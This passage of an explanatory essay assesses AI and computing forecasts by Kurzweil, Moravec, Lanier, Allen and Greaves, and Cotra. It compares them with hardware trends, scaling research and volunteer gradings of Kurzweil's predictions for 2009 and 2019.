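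Luu also says that chip engineers at the time would have told anyone who asked that the years of rapid improvement were about to end. He remembers that the end of Dennard scaling was so widely expected that undergraduate classes discussed it. His recollection has some documentary support, since the National Research Council cites a conference paper from June 2000 subtitled "The end of the road for conventional microarchitectures".

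However, not all the engineers acted on the warning. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, an online history, records that Intel introduced a processor design in 2000 that depended on ever higher clock speeds. Intel cancelled the design's planned successors in 2004, after test chips had reportedly used about 150 watts. Kurzweil's error is easier to understand given that the largest chipmaker also misjudged the limit, though he could have given the warnings more weight.

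The formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives about 3 × 10¹¹ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars in 2008. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a 649-dollar graphics card released that year, could do about three times as many 32-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's claim in 2010 was therefore reasonable for graphics chips.

The formula's figure for 2025, 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per 1,000 dollars, is far too high. Epoch AI measures AI chips in bit-operations, which multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Converted to 16-bit operations, its average for the end of 2025 is about 9 × 10¹³ per 1,000 dollars, less than 1/500 of the formula's figure. Google's TPU v6e, the best value among the chips Epoch AI measured, reaches only about 1/220 of it, even when priced at what Google pays to have the chip made.

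The gap is also widening, because the formula implies a doubling every 11 months by 2025. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, about 40 doublings from the average at the end of 2025. At one doubling every 1.7 years, that would take until the 2090s.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The computing power used for the largest AI systems has nevertheless grown faster than Kurzweil's formula would imply. From about 2010 to the mid-2020s, the computing used to train the largest models grew roughly fourfold a year. The GPU computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year over much of that time. The remaining threefold annual growth came mostly from companies spending more, along with longer training runs and chips better suited to the work.

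Sales of AI chips show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the amount of computing power bought per quarter rose about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, about 75% of that growth came from spending.

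A 16-fold rise in spending adds as much computing power as four doublings of price-performance, which would have taken seven to ten years at the rates Epoch AI measured. A forecast based on what 1,000 dollars buys can therefore be far too optimistic about prices and still not be too early about the computers that AI researchers use. But budgets can't grow like this for long, because another 16-fold rise would bring spending on AI chips to nearly a trillion dollars a quarter.

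## Would enough computing power bring intelligence?

None of the main forecasters believed that a fast enough computer would simply become intelligent. Kurzweil wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1999 that computing power was "necessary but not sufficient", and repeated the point in his 2001 essay. His critics disputed whether the other requirements would be met anywhere near as soon as the hardware was ready. One of them, the philosopher John Searle, argued that running a program could never by itself produce understanding, however fast the computer.

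### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in April 1999 under the title "I Married a Computer". In his best-known argument, by then about twenty years old, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules and hands back answers that convince everyone he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything either, because it also just manipulates symbols according to rules.

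Kurzweil replied that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor. He said that he himself understood English even though none of his neurons did. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he cannot work out from the symbols what they mean, and neither can the whole system. Moravec's *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999) called the argument "hoary" and blamed it on philosophers' intuitions that the newer sciences of mind contradicted.

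Searle and Kurzweil disagreed less than their tone suggests. Searle saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain with different chemistry, as long as it had the same power to cause consciousness. Kurzweil accepted that objective measurement can't reach subjective experience. If that is right, nothing a machine does can show whether it is conscious. Searle gave the example of his pocket calculator, which did arithmetic better than he did without any of the thoughts that go with it.

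Searle's Chinese room argument has no bearing on the dates Vinge and Moravec predicted. Searle assumes that the room gives convincing answers, so even if a machine could do everything a scientist does, he could still deny that it understood what it was doing. Vinge and Moravec forecast what machines would be able to do, and people can check that without settling the question of consciousness.

Kurzweil made one testable claim in the exchange, that a competent questioner would quickly unmask anything that didn't really understand human language. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's claim has to conclude either that chatbots have some understanding or that the people questioning them aren't competent.

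Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had already suggested the second possibility in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He thought a program would certainly win the annual Turing test competition within some years, but pointed out that a machine can also pass because people have lowered themselves to its level. For instance, Americans were borrowing money they didn't need because it improved the credit ratings that programs calculated for them.

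### Lanier's overnight index

Most of Lanier's essay is about software, where his claims are easier to check. He accepted that computers would keep getting faster, and that a machine a million times as fast as his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he thought software was hardly improving, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. In 1990 his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching, while his much faster laptop in 2000 took all night.

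Part of the reason is mathematical. A program that compares every file with every other file does about four times as much work when the number of files doubles. Even a computer twice as fast would then take about twice as long. Lanier also blamed "brittleness", the tendency of software to break completely when something small is wrong. Programmers avoid changing old code that works, so it piles up. He saw no sign that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new ideas.

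He dismissed the hope that somebody could start a neural network and wait for Moore's law to make it big enough to have a flash of insight and rewrite its own operating system. In every case he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly couldn't change much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Kurzweil replied to Lanier in July 2001 in *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge. He wrote that the connections in a brain work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet the brain still keeps up with the world. He concluded that methods that avoid Lanier's overheads must exist, and that people could find them by studying the brain. He also denied that software had stood still. He wrote that $5,000 in 1985 bought a speech recognition program that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours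 of training and couldn't follow continuous speech, while a dramatically better one cost $50 by 2001. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition was an exception.

Lanier was right that bigger problems need disproportionately more computing. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable values in the network multiplied by the amount of text, so making both ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing. AI companies decided the extra computing was worth paying for. Lanier was wrong to dismiss very large neural networks, although none became useful through a sudden flash of insight. They also avoid some of the brittleness he complained about when he wrote that software has to be perfect in a universe that "prefers statistics". Neural networks are statistical, so a misspelt question rarely stops a chatbot.

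### What happened to speech recognition

Speech recognition, Kurzweil's best example of improving software, soon became an example for the other side. In May 2010, EconLog (2010) quoted the writer Robert Fortner as saying that its accuracy "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". The blogger concluded that raw computer power isn't enough to solve complex problems, and said he had noticed years earlier that Kurzweil's predictions were too optimistic. Speech recognition was a good case to choose because computers had become much faster over the decade and plenty of companies wanted the product.

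An EconLog reader looked up Fortner's source and found that the curve he had reproduced simply ended in 2002. Fortner had left out a curve for conversational speech, which continued to 2004 and was still improving. The reader also pointed to a commercial dictation program whose maker, Nuance, claimed 99% accuracy without training by the user. But dictating clearly into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than a telephone conversation with a friend, so Nuance's figure is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary conversation. Fortner had exaggerated, but transcribing such conversation was still far from solved.

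Progress resumed at about the time he wrote, when researchers changed the method. Standard systems cut a recording into very short slices and used a fairly simple statistical model to estimate which speech sound each slice belonged to. Another part of the system then assembled the sounds into likely words. Between about 2009 and 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the simple model with a deep neural network, which has many layers of artificial neurons.

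*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compared a neural network with the older kind of speech recognition system on recorded telephone conversations. After training on about 300 hours of speech, the older system got 27.4% of words wrong and the neural network 18.5%. Five years later, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8% on a standard set of telephone calls, just below the 5.9% it measured for professional transcribers. IBM then found that careful transcribers could reach 5.1%, which Microsoft's system matched in 2017.

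EconLog's blogger was therefore right that faster computers weren't enough for the programs of 2001. But researchers had been trying neural networks on speech since the 1980s, and deep ones were too slow to train on large amounts of speech until graphics chips became cheap and powerful. Somebody extrapolating from hardware in 2001 would have predicted the eventual result but missed the slow decade before it. Extrapolating from accuracy in 2010 would have missed the improvement over the next six years.

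### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to intelligence as a whole in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

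Allen and Greaves's main argument was that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. The pair called this a "complexity brake". In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. They argued that even a perfect scan wouldn't be enough without knowing how all those parts behave. They also saw no exponential trend in brain science, which they said advances through irregular discoveries.

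Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with an argument he had already used against Lanier. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, and in 2001 he estimated that removing the repetition would leave only 23 million. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes a later estimate of 50 million, which he called "a level of complexity we can handle". He estimated that the connections in a brain contain about a million times as much information as the genome, and concluded that most of their detail must come from simple rules of growth, from chance and from learning.

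The Scientific American column objected that after a decade of studying the genome, geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity and had few medical results. Kurzweil's figure also leaves out the living cell needed to carry out the genome's instructions, and even a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand.

But he had a point about learning. A programmer can define and train a small language model with a few hundred lines of code, and training may produce billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

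AI Impacts thought the article gave too little evidence to judge whether progress was too slow, since Allen and Greaves had no measure of how far neuroscience or AI had to go. Fifteen years later, the article's argument about neuroscience looks sound. In October 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each connection behaves.

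The part about building from scratch has held up much less well. Allen and Greaves assumed that people would have to understand intelligence to build it, so whatever slowed that understanding would also slow AI. But people can train a neural network by knowing how to improve its answers, without knowing how it finds them. Researchers still can't explain in detail how a large language model produces most of what it writes. Allen and Greaves may still be right that human-level AI won't exist by 2045, but the difficulty of understanding intelligence is no longer much reason to expect that.

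### The route Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil was also wrong about how much AI would depend on neuroscience. In 2001 he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He expected researchers to begin by freezing a dead brain and scanning it slice by slice. By 2030 they would send billions of robots, each the size of a blood cell or smaller, through the capillaries of a living brain. They would use the scans to work out the methods of several hundred brain regions and reproduce them in software.

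He also thought genetic algorithms could help. These programs generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. Contrary to some accounts, he did not rely on them. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he explicitly denied that one huge genetic algorithm would reach human intelligence, and agreed that it would get stuck on solutions that no small change could improve.

AI companies took a route similar to one Kurzweil mentioned only briefly. In the 2001 essay he suggested training very large neural networks, combined with other methods, to extract knowledge from written documents. He predicted that computers would read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Modern language models learn by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, across much of what people have put online. Kurzweil's forecast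 was good, though it wasn't his main one and his date for useful machine reading was a few years early.

He also saw promise in networks with more realistic neurons. Some researchers were already building highly detailed models of nerve cells, and he contrasted these with the mathematically simplified versions in most neural networks of the time. The simplified versions remained standard, and an artificial neuron in a language model still does little more than multiply its inputs by stored numbers, add up the results and apply a simple function to the total. Moravec expected training to happen centrally on large computers, which was closer to what happened.

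Kurzweil allowed researchers about ten years to decode the brain after powerful enough hardware arrived. If AI meets his 2029 date, it won't be because they decoded the brain on time, so a correct date would be weak evidence for his method.

### Computing power or better algorithms?

The approach that worked, training neural networks, depends heavily on computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that each tenfold increase in computation, used efficiently, reduced a standard measure of prediction error by about 11%.

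This looks a little like Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", in which each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount to what software can do. Returns diminish here too, because each further 11% reduction in prediction error takes ten times as much computing power. But the Counterpoint was meant to explain why there would be no superhuman AI, and even a small reduction in error can enable a model to do a task it would otherwise fail.

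Better algorithms can substitute for computing power by letting people train an equally good model with less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is faster than Moore's law. Companies increased the computing they used even faster, so the paper attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to computing and the rest to algorithms.

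Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the algorithmic gains had come from. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient over those eleven years. When they removed individual improvements from small models and measured the effect, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Published results on other improvements added less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with model size.

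The credit can't be divided neatly between computing power and technique, because each depends on the other. The transformer would have been of little use on the computers of 2012, and the methods of 2012 would waste most of the power of today's computers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Differences in training computation explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among the best models, but technique mattered much more among smaller ones.

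These results support Moravec more than they support Lanier or Allen and Greaves. Moravec had argued that AI improves at about the rate of the hardware its researchers can use, and for language models that is roughly right. But the studies all cover a period in which thousands of people were also looking for better methods, so they can't show how much AI would have improved with more computing power but no new ideas. The slow decade in speech recognition suggests it might have improved very little.

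### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's approach in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used biological "anchors" to estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI, whereas Moravec had estimated how much a machine needs to run like a brain.

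Her smallest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, then:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations

The largest anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans, about 10⁴¹ calculations. Between the lifetime and evolution anchors, she placed estimates based on how much training various kinds of neural networks might need. She weighted each anchor, giving only 5% to the lifetime anchor and 10% to evolution. She then forecast how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve, and estimated about an even chance of transformative AI by 2050.

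The largest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the smallest. Even if training runs kept growing fourfold every year, it would take 28 years to get from the smallest to the largest. Most of the precision in the 2050 date therefore comes from Cotra's weights, which are judgments rather than measurements. She said so, and published the model so that other people could use their own weights.

In December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". Much of it is an imaginary conversation in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the same method had failed then and would fail again. He also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, as Charles Platt had complained such dates always were.

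This account of the history is unfair to Moravec, whose 2010 date was only for the hardware. In any case, one forecast would be a very small sample from which to conclude that a method never works.

Yudkowsky's argument about the mechanism is better. The amount of computing needed to build an intelligent machine depends on what the designers know and falls as they learn more, so it isn't a fixed number that biologists can discover. Evolution had no designer, so the amount it used shows little about how much an engineer needs. Brains also use computation so differently from machines that Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two to need the same amount.

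Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report mainly for setting rough bounds. The estimate of evolution's total computation, for example, gives some reason to think that a vastly larger search than anyone can now run would eventually produce intelligence. Setting such bounds is a much weaker use of the anchors than predicting a year, and Yudkowsky's objection weakens it less.

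Cotra's model accounted for designers learning more. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two or three years, reducing it by a factor of 10 to 32 over a decade. Ho and colleagues later estimated one halving every eight months, which gives a factor of about 33,000 over a decade. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this rate is reliable only for large models. If the faster rate is even roughly right, Cotra's model predicted transformative AI too late. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate earlier, to about 2040.

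Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky has clearly won the dispute. The largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ calculations by 2022 without producing anything close to transformative AI, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the number had no special meaning. This hardly counts against Cotra, who gave that anchor little weight. She can say that training computation was the right thing to track, since it has predicted the performance of language models well. Yudkowsky can say that her method went wrong where he expected, in its assumptions about how much people would learn, and that he already thought 2050 was too late when he criticised it.

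Forecasters still use models of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under the direction of human researchers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report that the central estimates of these forecasting models now fall in the 2030s. They think trends in computing carry "genuine predictive signal", because hardware economics and large investments support them. But they also find that the field has no resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods, and they want independent researchers to test the most influential forecasting models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

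## How many of Kurzweil's dated predictions came true?

Estimates of the share of Kurzweil's dated predictions that came true range from 7% to 94%. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters on life in 2009 and 2019, which together contain more than 200 claims that people can now check. Kurzweil graded the 2009 claims twice. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade both chapters, and Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

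| Grader | Predictions for | Number graded | Correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
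| Luu, 2022 | Various years | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – | – |

The "correct" column includes predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" and those that the volunteers called "weakly true".

### Kurzweil's two counts

In an October 2010 essay, Kurzweil went through 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. People still quote the 86% that he counted as entirely or essentially correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) repeats the figure, with the caution that some independent estimates are much lower.

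Kurzweil had given a different count in January of that year, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil objected to singling out seven when he had made 108. IEEE Spectrum reports that he rated 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct, 3 as partly correct and 2 as about ten years off. He rated the remaining one as wrong, but said it had been tongue in cheek.

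In October, Kurzweil counted 39 more predictions in the same book than he had in January, apparently because he divided the text more finely. The number he called partly correct rose from 3 to 17, and his score fell by eight percentage points. Since one person's grading can change that much within a year, small differences between graders mean very little.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a few years. He argued that the book made predictions for decades, not for single years. Some leniency about dates seems fair, but he was using a new forecast to grade an old one. If these predictions are not counted as correct, his October score is 78%.

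### The volunteers' grades for 2009

Armstrong first picked ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and graded them himself. He thought five were at least partly true and four at least partly false, and he couldn't classify the other one. Since one person's judgement is unreliable, he then recruited nine volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how they graded 172 statements on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

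Of the first group of volunteers' grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer graded every statement and so strongly influenced the total, but weighting the volunteers equally made little difference. A second group, recruited through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works, was harsher. Of its grades, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false.

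Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, but that even 30% was much better than chance for statements like these. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

The second half of that verdict is easier to defend than the first. The gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' is more than 40 percentage points, which is too large to blame on a few harsh graders. But nobody knows what score chance would produce. Statements picked at random would nearly all be false, and anyone with ordinary knowledge would do better than that. One of Armstrong's readers remembered that, as a high-school student, he had marked the predictions he agreed with in the margins of the book. A few hundred copies annotated that way in 1999 would make it possible to measure how much better Kurzweil did than his readers.

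### Why the graders disagree

Kurzweil wrote descriptions of future life rather than numbered forecasts, so every grader first had to decide where one prediction ended and the next began. For 2009, he predicted intelligent roads, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers graded this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, a score of 50%. A grader who treated the passage as a single prediction would probably have scored it zero, since the only surprising part was wrong.

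Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also lower Kurzweil's score. If he describes a new device and three ways people use it, and the device never appears, a grader can count one failure or four.

How graders treat partial credit matters at least as much. Another reader graded the same sample as Armstrong and gave Kurzweil a score of 10% to 20%, while Armstrong gave him about 50%. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was sound, while the reader required every part to be basically right. For example, if each prediction had three independent parts and Kurzweil got each part right 70% of the time, he would score 70% with a grader who counts parts and 34% with one who requires all three.

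Vague wording also caused disagreement over whether predictions had come true. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. Anissimov counted this as a failure. In January 2010 Kurzweil replied that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. By October he had narrowed the claim to most chips of two kinds, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but still graded the prediction as true. In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, called the chips a niche product. He cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up about 25% of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's essay cites a similar forecast of 6% for 2015 as evidence in his favour.

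Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephone software that translates between languages. In his October essay he wrote that no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009, but that by December translation programs were among the most popular programs for smartphones. One of his examples translated only between Spanish and English. He conceded that one could quibble about how commonly people used such programs. Rennie thought that anyone who had started a business in the 1990s based on this prediction could be in trouble.

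One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil says "typical" for what the reader would call "common", and uses "common" for anything commercially available, regardless of its price or how few people own it. This fits Kurzweil's defence of his prediction about glasses that project images into the eye. Military units and a few Japanese companies had them by 2010, and Kurzweil pointed out that he had never said most displays would be like that.

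Retelling can blur a prediction further. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare and that many of them would be no bigger than small birds, which was far from true of that year's wars. *Machines of Loving Grace* instead credits him with predicting that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009. That weaker prediction would be correct, since American forces were using many drones in Iraq and Afghanistan.

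Luu's 7% comes from a different set of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list. Luu graded an archived copy of the list from the time of the article. Wikipedia's editors had drawn on several of Kurzweil's books and had presumably chosen striking claims over dull ones, such as the prediction that local roads would stay conventional. A list of striking claims gives a lower score than a whole chapter, so Luu's figure doesn't contradict Armstrong's. If the list is a fair sample of the claims that made Kurzweil famous, those claims did much worse than the chapter as a whole.

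Other graders of the 2009 chapter were also critical. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, writing for Forbes, found most of the predictions wrong, and it singles out the prediction that advances in computing would bring "continued economic expansion". In 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s, but its economy was still about a fifth larger than in 1999. A grader could therefore mark the prediction right for the decade as a whole or wrong for 2009 itself.

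The graders also had their own leanings. Kurzweil had a reputation to protect, and it helped him sell books and lectures. The volunteers had no such interest, but some may not have known about technologies that existed only in laboratories or in the armed forces. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed testing how much this mattered by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and counting how many grades they changed. Volunteers who hadn't heard of a product should change their grade, while those who knew of it but thought it too rare to count should not.

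This would probably close some of the gap, but not most of it. In the disputes over chips, glasses and telephones, both sides knew that the products existed but disagreed about whether a few products were enough.

### Were the successes too easy?

Rennie argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that most of his other predictions had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail.

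His main example of a loophole was Kurzweil's prediction, in a February 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. They would be so small that people would have them in their clothes and surroundings, and images would be written directly onto the retina. This was wrong if taken literally. On a looser reading, it meant that smartphones and similar devices would do much of what computers did. But people could already buy a BlackBerry or a Treo in 2002, so in that sense computers had disappeared before Kurzweil gave the talk.

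Rennie's example of an unoriginal prediction was the one that admirers usually mention first. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases early in the next century. About 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and 124 million had it ten years later. But since 1981 the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, a network people used to look up numbers, buy train tickets and flirt with strangers. The French were using almost three million terminals by 1987, when American online services had about 750,000 customers. Novelists had also been describing networked societies for some time.

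Rennie shows that the idea wasn't new, but his own evidence also makes the forecast look better. He cites a 1987 New York Times article reporting that the vision of Americans banking and reading the news on home computers had "proved illusory". Informed people disagreed at the time about whether online services would ever catch on outside France. Kurzweil correctly predicted that they would, and he was roughly right about when. His forecast was useful even if a novelist had thought of it first.

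In the same book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. (*Machines of Loving Grace* gives his deadline as 2000.) The prediction was unambiguous because chess has an agreed champion and fixed rules.

Rennie's objection works better against the 1999 book, where Kurzweil tended to attach a bold claim to a safe one. He correctly predicted that by 2009 people would mostly use portable computers much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of 1999. But he also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, some of them in rings and earrings. He was right that schools would use more software and distance learning, but he expected pupils to work mainly by voice and stylus on computers weighing less than a pound, while software taught them and teachers looked after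 their motivation and well-being.

Kurzweil presented both a cautious and a bold forecast for cancer drugs, but committed himself only to the cautious one. In the main text, he wrote only that a new class of drugs, which cut off a tumour's blood supply, would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere in the book, a fictional interviewer from the future tells him that this was an understatement, because such treatments have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that.

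Kurzweil generally answered his critics by saying that they picked out his failures and left out everything else. He told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability, but that reviews should be free of selection bias and of "myopic interpretations" of his words. In his October essay he complained that a commentator had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. He began his reply to Rennie by objecting to the word "foolproof", and dwelt on it. The magazine then admitted that an editor had added the word after Rennie checked the text.

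Grading the whole chapter is the right response to the fair complaint about selection, but it doesn't answer the charge that the successes were easy, because a complete list includes the easy predictions too. For his second study, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was. His example, "People will breathe oxygen", counts as true. A forecaster can therefore raise the score by adding safe statements or by making the same forecast many times. For example, faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster programs count as three predictions, but they will mostly succeed or fail together.

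Graders could correct for this by weighting each prediction by how surprising it was in 1999. That requires knowing what other people expected at the time, and by 2010 hardly anyone could remember those expectations without being influenced by what had happened since. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies for developing better ways to judge such forecasts.

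### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's chapter on 2019. He divided it into 105 statements and sent them to 46 volunteers, of whom 34 returned grades. Most graded every statement, and together they made 3,078 judgements. Armstrong asked them to ignore the pandemic and judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019.

The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were rated true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers Armstrong had recruited in the same way in 2013 had rated 42% of the earlier predictions true or weakly true, so Kurzweil seems to have been much less accurate at twenty years than at ten. But the drop is only six points from the Youtopia group's 30%. No group graded both chapters, so some of the decline may come from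 differences between graders.

The volunteers agreed fairly well. The standard deviation of their grades for a statement averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, where 0 would mean everybody gave the same grade and 2 would mean half said "true" and half said "false". They were unanimous about five statements, and called all five false.

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst, and Armstrong noted that many of the unanimous failures were in this area. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so sharp that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He had also expected an artificial sense of touch, over the whole body, that was "widely available and fully convincing". In 2019 people could buy headsets for games, but these did not provide such a sense of touch.

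Kurzweil predicted that computers would be largely invisible, hidden in walls, tables, chairs, clothing, jewellery and bodies. Of the 30 volunteers who graded this prediction, 16 called it false, 11 weakly false and two weakly true, while one couldn't decide. Nobody called it true. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* also rejected it, saying that apart from watches, computers had not got into any of these places and had, if anything, become more visible. But one reader of the results thought the volunteers' grades were unjustifiable, because his keys, toothbrush, chargers and headphones had chips in them, as did some of his cables and wall sockets.

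The reader counted any chip as a computer, as Kurzweil had in 2010 when he defended his prediction about clothing and jewellery by pointing to music players worn as pins. Most volunteers were considering the same objects but seem to have counted only things a person would use as a computer. By the reader's definition, the prediction was nearly right, but it would also have been fairly safe, since by 1999 manufacturers were already putting chips into cars, watches and washing machines.

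Other hardware predictions are easier to judge. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of computing circuitry by 2019, but chips were still made of silicon that year.

Kurzweil's predictions about language software were more accurate. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded some of the earlier predictions himself thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but made generally much better forecasts about software. By 2020 programs could transcribe speech and translate ordinary conversation reasonably well. The reader pointed out that most of this had become true only in the previous few years, and that nobody in 1999 would have forecast it by extrapolating from the methods then in use. Kurzweil also predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used. He was wrong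 about genetic algorithms but right about neural networks, though many AI researchers in 1999 would have dismissed both predictions.

His medical predictions failed by wide margins. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his prediction that human life expectancy would have risen to "over one hundred" with the actual US figure, which was 78.9 years and had recently been falling.

The prediction with the best average grade in the chapter was a social one, that the existence of a human underclass would continue to be an issue. It scored 1.3, where 1 means true. Armstrong argued that it was less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Still, Kurzweil didn't need to know anything about technology to predict that an old problem would persist.

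One reader looked for patterns in the grades with a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of predictions with similar grades. The strongest pattern accounted for only 14% of the variation and the next for 11%, so no simple grouping separated the good predictions from the bad ones. This gives little support to the idea that Kurzweil understood software and society but not bodies. The virtual reality failures are clear, but a subject's record often depends on a handful of statements and on how boldly Kurzweil worded them.

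### Was he right but ten years early?

By 2019, some of Kurzweil's admirers were saying that most of his predictions for 2009 had now come true and that he had been a decade early. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029.

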